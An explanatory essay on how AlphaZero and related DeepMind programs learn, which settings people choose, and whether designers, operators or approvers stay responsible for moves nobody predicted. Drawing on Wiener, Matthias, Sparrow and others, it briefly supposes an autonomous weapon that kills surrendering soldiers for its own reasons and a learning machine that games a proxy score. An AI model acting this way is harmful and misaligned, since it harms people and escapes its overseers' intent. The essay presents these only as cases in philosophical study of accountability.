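# Human control and responsibility in self-taught game-playing systems such as AlphaZero

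## How AlphaZero learns and what its designers decide

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, introduced it in 2017. Its designers gave it the rules of each game but showed it no human games. It learned from games it played against itself, at first choosing its moves at random. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that after nine hours of training in chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

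AlphaZero's designers wrote the program, but nobody chose its moves. The designers could not have predicted what it would play in a given position, and they still cannot fully explain many of its moves. This may mean that no person controlled the moves, which would make it unclear who could be responsible for them. On the other hand, people decided a great deal, including what counts as winning, how the program takes in the board, and how long it trains. Chess and Go are convenient games for examining whether people had control and responsibility, because their rules are exact, DeepMind published most of the settings, and a lost game does little harm.

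### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaZero belongs to a family of programs, and what people supplied changed from each program to the next.

AlphaGo, the first program in the family, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a larger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. People gave AlphaGo the rules, hand-designed features of Go positions and, according to DeepMind (2017), records of thousands of human games. The program contained two neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose numerical settings, called weights, are adjusted in small steps during training. DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it through self-play. It trained the other to predict the winners of self-play games. The family's most famous surprise, move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, therefore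 came from a program that had first learned by imitating people.

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without human games. People supplied the rules, a scoring method and a few facts about the board. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists these facts: the input has the shape of the 19 × 19 grid, and a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. Human scoring conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, so the team trained the program with Tromp-Taylor scoring and then played its matches under Chinese rules. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. The comparison with Master is more informative because Master used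 the same learning algorithm but began from human games and kept the hand-designed features.

AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to chess and shogi. People supplied the rules of each game and, with small exceptions, one set of learning settings for all three. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, who introduced the program in the 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped the rotations and reflections of the board, since pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. They also had the network estimate the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win 55 per cent of its games against the best previous one before it could generate training games, but they removed this test in AlphaZero and continually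 updated a single network instead.

AlphaZero's look-ahead search uses a perfect simulator of the rules to work out which position a move leads to, list the legal moves there, and detect when the game is over. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), also learns a model of the game, and its search uses that model's predictions instead of the simulator. As a result, the search can continue past checkmate. People still supplied the real game for MuZero to play in, the game's results, and the legal moves in the actual position on the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go.

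The abstract's phrase for this, "without any knowledge of the game rules", is accurate for the look-ahead but slightly overstated for the set-up as a whole. In chess, the team lengthened the history that the network receives from 8 positions to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly, a change that only someone who knows the drawing rules of chess would think to make. With each new system, people supplied less knowledge about good play, but they still decided how the learning worked. Designers chose settings that affect every step of AlphaZero's training loop.

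### The training loop

The loop begins with the policy and value network, which takes a position s and returns a pair (p, v). The list p gives a probability p_a for each move a. The number v estimates the expected result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In the papers, this is written (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's weights. The weights start out random, so p and v initially carry no information about chess.

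Next comes the tree search, which explores possible continuations from the position on the board. In training, DeepMind allowed it 800 visits per move (the papers call them simulations). On each visit the search follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that it has not examined before. The network evaluates that position once, and the search carries the resulting v back along the line, updating the average value of every move in it. Wherever the line could branch, the search takes the move with the largest

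Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move. P is the probability that the network gave the move before any look-ahead, its p_a. "Total visits" counts visits to all the moves available at that point, and "visits to the move" counts visits to this one. The constant c sets the size of the second term, which is a bonus for moves with a high P but few visits. The bonus shrinks as visits to the move accumulate. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the search puts values on a scale from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win) because Q is added to a term that contains P.

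In an invented example of the formula, the search has made 100 visits from a position, 60 to move A and 40 to move B. Q is 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. The network gave A a probability of 0.10, B a probability of 0.60, and thirty other moves 0.01 each. The search has not tried any of those thirty moves.

| | Q | P | Visits | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 60 | 0.50 + 0.10 × 10/61 = 0.516 | 0.508 |
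| Move B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.40 + 0.60 × 10/41 = 0.546 | 0.473 |

With c = 1 the search explores B next, although A has the better average, while with c = 0.5 it explores A. The choice switches at a c of about 0.77. If the averages did not change, at c = 1 B would receive fourteen more visits before the search returned to A. DeepMind's c starts at 1.25 and grows with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800, so the search would explore B at the published setting.

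Whoever picks c decides how much weight the network's first guess gets relative to what the look-ahead has found, in every position of every game. They don't choose between A and B, and they will probably never see this position. Most of the designers' control over AlphaZero's play is similarly indirect and very general.

When the visits run out, the program chooses its move from the visit counts, not directly from the scores that guided the exploration. If the search in the example stopped with 60 visits to A and 40 to B, A would be the most-visited move, even with B next in line for exploration. In matches, AlphaZero normally plays the most-visited move. In training, its early moves are more varied. A copy of DeepMind's pseudocode posted by a GitHub user (erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*) has the program sample the first 30 moves of a game, counting both players' moves, and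 play the most-visited move after that. If it samples in proportion to visits, it would choose B 40% of the time in the example.

The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules then give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Each position goes into a store of training data together with z, seen from the side of the player to move, and with π, the share of the visits that each move received there. Training draws positions at random from the most recent million games and adjusts the weights slightly, so as to reduce

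(z − v)² − π · log p + c′ · |weights|²

The bracket contains the difference between the actual result and the result the network predicted. The middle term multiplies each move's share of visits π_a by the logarithm of the network's probability p_a and adds up the products. With the minus sign in front, this term is smallest when p equals π. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by c′, a small constant (0.0001) unrelated to the c of the search. It keeps the weights from growing large, to guard against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data.

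In the example, π is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, while the network's probabilities were 0.10 and 0.60. The middle term is therefore 1.59. It would have been 0.67 if the network's probabilities had matched π, so the adjustment raises the probability of A. If the network's estimate v was 0.3 and the game ended in a draw, the squared gap is 0.09, and the adjustment also lowers v.

The new weights go back into self-play, and the loop repeats. It works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. A network that learns to imitate the search makes better first guesses, which make the next search stronger. Searching can make play much stronger than relying on the first guess alone. In the Go paper, Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale with its search and at 3,055 when it plays the network's most probable move. A 200-point lead means winning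 about three games in four.

The designers want training to improve the game result, which enters the loop only through z. Nothing in the formula rewards attacking play, keeping one's pieces, or choosing moves that a person could follow.

### What people set and what the program learns

A design choice is anything that people set before or around the learning. For AlphaZero in chess, the main ones were these.

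| Set by people | Published value for chess |
|---|---|
| Rules | Complete; the search uses them for legal moves, resulting positions and endings |
| Scoring | Win +1, draw 0, loss −1; a game that reaches 512 moves (256 by each player) counts as a draw |
| Board encoding | 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares as input; 4,672 possible moves as output |
| Network | One network with two outputs; 20 residual blocks, 256 filters per layer |
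| Search settings | 800 visits per move in training; c starting at 1.25, with a second constant of 19,652 that governs its growth |
| Exploration noise | Random (Dirichlet) noise with parameter 0.3, making up a quarter of P for the moves in the current position |
| Size of the weight adjustments | Learning rate of 0.2, cut tenfold after 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 steps |
| Training budget | 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each; 44 million games; about 9 hours; 5,000 specialised chips (TPUs) to generate the games |
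| **Learned in training** | **The network's weights: random at the start, more than 22 million numbers** |

Most of these values appear in the preprint by Silver and colleagues and in the pseudocode that erenon posted. The network's dimensions are in the documentation of OpenSpiel, an open-source library for game research. The number of weights can be calculated from those dimensions. Each layer inside the blocks has 256 × 256 × 9 weights, or about 590,000, and there are at least 38 such layers.

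The encoding contains little human judgement about chess. Twelve grids mark where each kind of piece stands for either side, and two more mark repeated positions. The network receives these fourteen grids for the current position and each of the seven before it, 112 in all. Seven more grids hold the colour of the player to move, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which counts towards a fifty-move draw. The rules require all of this information, and nobody told the network that a queen is worth more than a pawn. The 2016 version of Stockfish, by contrast, scored positions by features that people had written down, such as pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight.

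DeepMind's claim that the program had no knowledge beyond the rules needs a small qualification, as the preprint shows. The team scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves and based the maximum game length on the typical game length. These typical values come from how people and programs play chess, not from the rules. They probably have only a slight influence on how the program plays.

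People chose some settings only indirectly. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's team decided to judge search settings by their results in self-play and used a statistical optimisation program to find the best ones. For AlphaZero, the team reused one set of values across all three games and varied only the noise and the learning rate.

The published sources also disagree on some details. The preprint gives 64 chips for training the network, and the journal article gives 16. Another discrepancy concerns the value of Q that the search assigns to a move it has not yet tried. The *Alphazero Primer* of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's algorithm, states that AlphaZero gives such moves the value of a draw. In the pseudocode the value is 0, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, where it would be a loss. The search would be readier to try new moves if they started as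 draws than if they started as losses. The papers do not discuss this starting value, and it is hard to tell whether anyone at DeepMind thought of it as a decision.

Lc0's developers chose to start an untried move at a value somewhat below that of the position it is played from. They also replaced the single expected result with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the residual network with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The table therefore lists one set of design choices among several that are known to work. It does not show how strongly each choice shapes the resulting play, which is an empirical question.

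People also decided how the finished program behaved in competition. In the preprint's matches, it resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 per cent. In the later matches against Stockfish, it spent one twentieth of its remaining time on each move, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The program did not learn during these matches, and people could change these settings quickly.

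### What people mean by opacity

DeepMind's engineers can inspect every weight and every line of AlphaZero's code. A system is opaque if people with such access still cannot explain why it produced a given output. In discussions of game programs, "opacity" refers to at least three different failures, which do not always occur together.

The only general way to find out which move AlphaZero will play is to run it, but the same was true of engines that learned nothing. Stockfish's programmers knew every feature in its evaluation, but it searched 60 million positions a second, so they could not have predicted its next move in a complicated position either. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, recalls early artificial intelligence programs whose behaviour "appeared not to have been programmed into them". Unpredictable moves are therefore not unique to self-play.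 AlphaZero's designers could also predict other things about it with confidence, for instance that its moves would be legal and would tend to win.

People may also be unable to explain a move after seeing it, because AlphaZero is partly opaque. Its search leaves a record, and the journal article by Silver and colleagues includes one from a game against Stockfish in which AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 and eventually pushed one to d5. The record lists the most-visited positions after 100 visits, after 1,000, and so on up to a million, with an estimated value for each, so anyone can follow how the preference shifted. But it doesn't explain why the network valued one position above another, which depends on millions of weights at once. MuZero's record is even harder to read, because the "positions" in its look-ahead are internal states, and nothing in the training requires them to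 match a chessboard.

Finally, people may be unable to state the general strategy. This is separate from explaining single moves, since a generalisation can be true without predicting any particular move. For example, the journal article reports that AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term advantage in several games. The programmers of the 2016 Stockfish could print its whole evaluation as a list of features and weights. AlphaZero's equivalent is a set of unlabelled numbers that nobody wrote. Learning seems to have reduced people's ability to state a program's strategy much more than their ability to predict its moves.

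### What people mean by responsibility

"Responsibility" is an equally loose word, and an argument about self-taught programs can go wrong if the word changes meaning partway through. An episode from the Stockfish matches helps distinguish four senses. One opponent was a version of Stockfish with a fixed opening book, so the same game might have been repeated many times. DeepMind's team had AlphaZero choose its opening moves with a small amount of randomness, which avoided duplicate games but also led to more losses.

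In the weakest sense, to be responsible for something is to have caused it. In this sense, the random setting and the opponent's good play were both responsible for some of those losses, and a power cut can be responsible for a lost game. AlphaZero is certainly responsible in this sense too, which is one reason why saying "the machine was responsible" settles so little.

A person can also be responsible in the sense of having a duty. Whoever organised the matches, for example, had a duty to make them a fair and informative test. This kind of duty exists before the event, whether or not anything later goes wrong.

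Being answerable for a choice means that others may fairly ask for an account of it and are owed one, even if nobody did wrong. The team is answerable for the randomness, which it explained in a note to the article, and for the conditions of the matches. In the preprint, Stockfish had one minute per move and a gigabyte of memory for storing positions. For the journal article, the team gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and according to the wiki, Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. Because the team chose these conditions, readers can ask it how much the first result depended on them.

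Deserving blame or credit takes more than causing an outcome and having to answer for it. On the usual understanding, people are blameworthy only if they knew or should have known what might happen, could have acted otherwise, and had no good enough reason for what they did. The team caused the extra losses and must answer for them, but it was sensible to accept some lost games for a varied test, and it would be odd to blame anyone. Credit has similar conditions. The journal article's statement of contributions credits David Silver, Julian Schrittwieser, Thomas Hubert and Ioannis Antonoglou with designing the algorithm and names the people who wrote the program and ran the experiments, but it credits nobody with the pawn move to d5.

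## The view that learning leaves nobody responsible

The worry that people do not control programs that learn is more than half a century older than AlphaZero. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He attacked the common reassurance that people will always control the machines they build because nothing comes out of a machine except what people put into it. His main example was checkers programs from IBM.

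### Wiener's checkers programs

The simplest game program Wiener described scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program uses the same factors, but from time to time it stops to review the record of earlier games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and continues playing with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs could beat their programmers. Wiener concluded that such programs "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

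"Completely" is an important qualification, because the programmer still chose the factors and Wiener accepted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they make. But he thought they might well do so too late. A machine can finish a task long before anyone works out how it did it, and by then criticism is useless. He compared people in this position to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react.

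AlphaZero's training is a good example of this difference in speed. The program played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, roughly 1,400 a second, so nobody could have followed what it was learning at the time. Its matches are a much worse example, because the weights had stopped changing by then and DeepMind's team could have tested the program for as long as it liked before letting it play anyone.

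Wiener also argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough, because people need information to know when to do it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Someone who sets a bottle factory to produce as much as possible could stop it at any time, but might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The problem is milder in self-play, because the designers constantly receive game results. They can tell from these whether the program is getting stronger, but they learn little about how it plays.

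Wiener was also concerned about the scoring rule. He expected that armed forces might use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a future war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. This is hardly a problem in chess, because AlphaZero's developers wanted it to win games and scored it on winning. The problem is far more serious where the score only stands in for what people want.

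This does not imply that nobody is responsible. If anything, Wiener gave the builders an extra duty when they cannot intervene in time, which is that they "had better be quite sure" they have given the machine the purpose they really want. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that even Wiener's claim about control was wrong.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, went from lost control to lost responsibility in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

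1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so they do not have enough control over its actions.
3. Therefore, it is not fair to hold any of them responsible for those actions.

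Matthias adds that society cannot realistically give these machines up, so it has to face the gap.

The first premise is about how people usually divide responsibility for machines. The buyer learns what a device will do from the manufacturer's manual or from common understanding. A buyer who then uses the device takes over both control of it and responsibility for it. In one of Matthias's examples, someone who burns down his house with a candle is solely responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode.

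Nobody can write the manual for a learning machine. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system had altered its own settings since installation, and that nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this wait. The company might still be at fault for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but Matthias treats that as a different question.

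He supports the second premise with a history of programming, in which the programmer gradually turns from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms". The coder writes every statement and can find and fix every error. People can't read the knowledge stored in a neural network and can only infer it by testing. If the network goes on learning while in use, the tests go out of date. In genetic programming, where simulated evolution writes the program, designers lose control even over its structure.

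AlphaZero falls somewhere in the middle of this history, so it is a weaker example of the responsibility gap than it first appears. Matthias grants that the designer of a neural network still defines its architecture, its inputs and outputs, and what they mean. His strongest cases, such as the elevator, are machines that keep learning among the people they affect. AlphaZero had finished learning before its matches, so whatever DeepMind's team found out about it beforehand would still have been true while it played.

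"Predict" is also ambiguous, since DeepMind's team could at least foresee that AlphaZero's moves would be legal and probably good. Matthias discusses this kind of general knowledge in a footnote, arguing that even if 97 per cent of elevators operate within 1 per cent of their best performance, this does not rule out errors or help settle who is responsible. His standard is very demanding, and people disagree about whether general predictions are enough for responsibility.

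An outcome for which nobody is responsible is not always a problem. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. A lost game of chess is, at worst, an accident of this sort. The argument is much more troubling when somebody ought to answer for the outcome.

### Sparrow's three candidates

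In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an outcome of this kind. An autonomous military aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken its target. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow considers who could be charged instead and rules out each candidate.

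The programmers built the aircraft to make its own decisions. Sparrow argues that the more its actions come from its own ends and experience, the less reason there is to hold the programmers responsible for what it does. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose this target. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's conclusion that people who insist on holding such officers responsible will sometimes be blaming them for "actions over which they had no control". That leaves the machine, but Sparrow thinks nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

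Matthias thinks society must live with learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use learning weapons in war. He holds that a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. He allows for accidents in which nobody can, but considers a weapon unacceptable if it typically causes such deaths.

The argument does not carry over easily to AlphaZero. Sparrow's aircraft acts on something like beliefs, desires and values, which it can revise for itself. He says that weapons which merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. In *Autonomy*, Michael Wheeler similarly distinguishes a fully autonomous agent, which would form its own plan of life and revise it in the light of experience, from existing systems, which are autonomous only in the milder sense that people have ceded some control to them. AlphaZero is autonomous in the milder sense,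 since it pursues only the end that people gave it, which is winning.

This makes it easy to rule out blaming the machine, but much harder to excuse the programmers. Sparrow excuses the aircraft's programmers mainly because its actions come from its own ends, but AlphaZero has no ends of its own in that sense. The only remaining reason to excuse AlphaZero's programmers is that they could not predict its moves, which is Matthias's argument.

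### Move 37

The standard example of such unpredictability is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Go players count lines from the edge of the board, and a shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. People commonly do this to a stone on the third line. Lee's stone was on the fourth, where pressing it down usually gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

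Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, collects reactions from a documentary about the match. One commentator called it a "totally unthinkable move". Fan Hui, the European champion and one of the judges, recalled his shock at a move that people never play because it is bad, although he could not say why it was bad. He came to admire how it made all the earlier stones work together. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind, and he called it creative and beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, though some observers thought it stayed balanced for a good while after move 37, and commentators only later picked out the move as decisive.

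AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human player would have made the move. This figure presumably came from the network that DeepMind had trained on human games, which supplied the probability P in AlphaGo's search formula. With c set to 1, an untried move with a P of 0.0001 would receive a bonus of only 0.001 after 100 visits to the position, and 0.1 after a million. The low probability therefore counted heavily against the move, and AlphaGo could only have chosen it because the search found that it led to good results.

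The estimate measures how unusual the move was for a human expert, whereas Matthias's second premise is about what the makers of a machine can predict. DeepMind's engineers could not predict AlphaGo's ordinary moves either, and they had no more control over move 35 than over move 37. If there is a responsibility gap, it covers the whole game, and move 37 only makes it easier to notice.

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, makes a similar argument about the match as a whole by asking who beat Lee Sedol. If AlphaGo were simply a tool, the winners would be the people who built it. But they had deliberately built a program whose moves they could not foresee, and one of them, Thore Graepel, said at the time that the moves were out of the team's hands. Most reports credited AlphaGo with the victory, and a ranking website listed it as the second-best player in the world.

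How people report a victory is weak evidence of who deserves the credit, since racing results also name the horse as the winner. Gunkel does not conclude that AlphaGo itself was responsible. He points out that it could not answer questions about its moves, so its programmers and the commentators had to explain them. This suggests that people remained answerable for AlphaGo's play. But nobody could easily claim credit for move 37 itself, as with AlphaZero's pawn move to d5.

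Simpson also separates responsibility from blame and credit. He describes move 37 as showing "unpredictable brilliance", and expects similar surprises from AI systems that advise military commanders. If a commander used an approved system as instructed and followed a strange recommendation, Simpson would neither blame her for losing nor praise her for winning. But he insists that some individual or organisation is always responsible, chiefly whoever authorised the system and regulates its use. Even they might not deserve blame if the expected benefits justified the risk.

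On this account, somebody is always responsible, even when nobody is to blame. It also exposes a weakness in Sparrow's argument, which works only if he has listed everyone who could be responsible. His list leaves out the people who approve a weapon for service, who are not its programmers and are usually not the officers who order it into action. In AlphaGo's match, the corresponding decision was to enter the program and let it choose every move. The person who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board was only carrying out its choices, and it would be strange to hold him responsible for them.

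Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, apply the work of Matthias and Gunkel to AI agents that act in the economy. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo. They are most concerned about agents whose owners nobody can identify, perhaps because the owner has died or is hiding behind shell companies. They suggest that the authorities could then impose sanctions on the agent itself, much as courts can seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. AlphaGo's play was surprising, but everyone knew who owned it. This kind of responsibility gap has little to do with learning, since it could also arise with an agent whose behaviour is entirely predictable.

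### Engines that people wrote by hand

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, remarked in 2018 that a chess program's style usually reflects its programmers' prejudices, but that AlphaZero's does not. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in a 1997 match, for example, judged positions largely by features that people had chosen. If Kasparov is right, learning removed a connection between a program's makers and the way it plays.

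Deep Blue's moves could also surprise its programmers. They were far weaker players than Kasparov, and if they could have predicted its moves, they could have beaten him themselves. If unpredictable moves are enough to create a responsibility gap, then hand-written engines had already created one, and it is a mistake to attribute the gap to learning.

A defender of the gap can reply that people could trace Deep Blue's moves to rules that somebody wrote. Matthias argues more generally that when a program stores its knowledge as explicit facts and rules, people can inspect the rules at any time and correct them. With a neural network, they can only run tests and look at the results.

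In an invented example, a hand-written engine gives up a knight for a pawn, and its programmers trace the reason. They print the line of play the engine expected and the score of the final position, counted in pawns: −2 for material, +2.6 for the attack on the enemy king and +0.3 for mobility, or +0.9 in all. The best quiet alternative led to a position worth +0.5. The engine gave up the knight because somebody had set a high weight for king attacks. With that weight a sixth lower, the total would have been about +0.47, and the engine would have played the quiet move (assuming that the quiet line's score involved no king attack). For AlphaZero, the programmers could print the two lines and their values, perhaps 0.62 and 0.58, but not a breakdown of those values by feature.

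This difference is real, but it concerns only the scores at the ends of the lines. The choice of move also depends on the search, which has to establish that the opponent has no better reply anywhere along the way. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played examined 60 million positions a second, or 3.6 billion in a minute. Someone reading one position a second without stopping would need 114 years to read that many. AlphaZero is easier to follow in this respect, because it examined only about 60,000 positions a second.

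Matthias seems to accept that a program can be hard to follow in this way without creating a responsibility gap. He discusses programs that search for deductions from stored facts and rules, in an order the programmer does not always know. He says this is not a big problem in itself, since people can still check and correct the stored facts and rules. That answer is reasonable for single rules. In a chess engine, however, changing one weight alters the scores of a vast number of positions, and the programmers cannot tell from reading the rule how the engine will now play. They have to run test games, as the makers of a self-taught program do.

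The line between written and learned programs isn't sharp either. Kasparov's remark would be partly true of the checkers programs that Wiener described, because people wrote the factors and the machine learned the weights. A programmer could have looked up the weight such a program gave to mobility, but nobody would have chosen it.

The comparison raises a problem for Matthias's second premise. If the premise is about predicting particular moves, it applies to Deep Blue as much as to AlphaZero. If it is about inspecting what the program has stored, it does distinguish AlphaZero from Deep Blue, but inspection mostly helps people after a move, when they can read the rule behind it, explain the move and perhaps change the engine before its next game. Being able to read the rule gave Deep Blue's programmers no more control over a move while the engine was choosing it than DeepMind's team had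 over move 37.

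## The view that designers remain responsible for what the system learned

Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener appeared in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. According to *Arthur Samuel*, a tribute written after his death in 1990, he did the best work between 1949 and the late 1960s on getting computers to learn from experience. Yet he denied that learning gave a machine any purposes beyond those of its programmer.

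### Samuel's claim

Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In the passage, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints, he says that any intention a machine seems to have is either one the programmer specified in advance or a "subsidiary" one that follows from the programmer's own intentions by rules the programmer also specified. He thought that anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

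The claim can cover learning because it includes subsidiary intentions. Samuel wanted his program to win at checkers. If it came to favour moves that kept its pieces mobile, that preference was still his in his view, because the program had derived it from that goal using a learning rule he had written.

His position softened little over time. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) reviewed a 1952 paper by Wiener and found that Wiener had once agreed with him. Wiener had written that the danger in machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still true of the far more complex computers of 1981, and he called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession". The 1981 comments show only that he still denied machines a will of their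 own, which is the less controversial half of his 1960 argument. He did not repeat the other half, that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in.

### A queen given up for position

In a hypothetical example, a chess club borrows AlphaZero for a team match. DeepMind's team designed, trained and tested the program, the club's committee decided to enter it, and a club member starts it at the board. On move 24, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight, a pawn and lasting control of the centre. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight three, this leaves it five pawns behind. Its search estimated the expected result at +0.30 after the sacrifice and +0.22 after the best quiet move. It loses the game forty moves later, and the club loses the match.

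The loss does not show that the sacrifice was a mistake. An estimate of +0.30 would be exactly right if AlphaZero won five of every ten such games, drew three and lost two.

On Samuel's view, the programmers wanted to win, and the training procedure they wrote turned that aim into a preference for controlling the centre over keeping a queen. The sacrifice is therefore a subsidiary intention of theirs. Samuel was writing about intention, not blame, but it seems to follow that the programmers are answerable for the move itself, much as a player would be. This is hard to accept, since the move might have astonished them as much as anyone else. Later defenders of human responsibility mostly look instead for a decision that somebody knowingly made.

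### Decisions about building and running the machine

Deborah Johnson, an ethicist of technology at the University of Virginia, argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) that Matthias and Sparrow treat two decisions as one. She says people can decide to put an uncontrollable machine into operation without also deciding to accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. She thinks neither decision is inevitable, because engineers, funders, regulators and buyers all influence which machines get built. Any responsibility gap would therefore exist because people chose to allow it. As an example of such influence, she points to a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense that put less weight on robots acting alone and more on robots helping people decide.

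She means responsibility in the sense of accountability, a relationship between someone who must explain and justify their conduct and a "forum" that can question and judge them, such as an employer, a profession or the public. Shared expectations determine what people owe the forum. Because many people contribute to any modern machine, each answers for their own part.

In the case of the lost queen, the forum is the club's members. DeepMind's team owes them an account of the design and of anything it told the club about how the program plays. The committee has to explain why it entered AlphaZero, and the person at the board has to show that he set it up as instructed, such as by giving it the right amount of thinking time. Nobody owes an explanation of move 24 itself, unless the club and DeepMind agreed beforehand that someone would give one.

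Matthias could accept most of this and still object that he asked whom it would be fair to hold responsible, and people can agree on unfair arrangements. The club could, for example, make its treasurer answer for every game that AlphaZero loses. Johnson has a reason to prefer the designers to the treasurer, since holding developers responsible keeps pressure on them to make machines safe and reliable. But this is a reason to give them a duty from now on, and it does not show that they had control over what has already happened.

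Vincenzo Calderonio, a legal researcher at the University of Pisa, argues that people keep control through the decision to run the system. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person's only task is to press the start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car works but differs from the blueprint. Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person responsible for the whole result, which that person could neither foresee nor control. He still denies that the robots decided anything, because their program allowed for such adaptations from the start. In his view, nothing would have happened without the button press, which was the last point at which anyone's will contributed to the outcome.

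He applies the same reasoning to the commander in Sparrow's example. The commander could have left the weapon switched off and could foresee that it might make errors, even without knowing which ones.

One objection is that capable systems outgrow this kind of control. Sparrow had compared programmers to parents, who stop being responsible for their children's actions once the children have left their care. Calderonio replies that a program never leaves anyone's care, because someone has to start it and give it an input however capable it becomes, whereas a person can decide to stay in bed when the alarm clock rings.

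In the chess example, the club member pressed the button, but he was carrying out the committee's decision. It makes more sense to hold the committee answerable for staking a match on a program that it knew would sometimes lose. DeepMind's team made the same kind of decision earlier, when it started the training. Anyone in this position has real but very coarse control, because they can prevent everything that follows by not starting but cannot choose one outcome over another. Calderonio himself claims that the argument narrows the responsibility gap without closing it.

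### Answering for a move that nobody can explain

The club's members will probably want to know why AlphaZero gave up its queen, and nobody can tell them in detail. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, holds that people remain responsible anyway. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that people who put a system to use must already have judged it fit for some purpose, and that others can examine this judgement even if they cannot follow the system's workings. They can ask what the designers wanted the system to do, what they assumed and why they built it as they did. They can also compare its inputs with its outputs and examine its effects.

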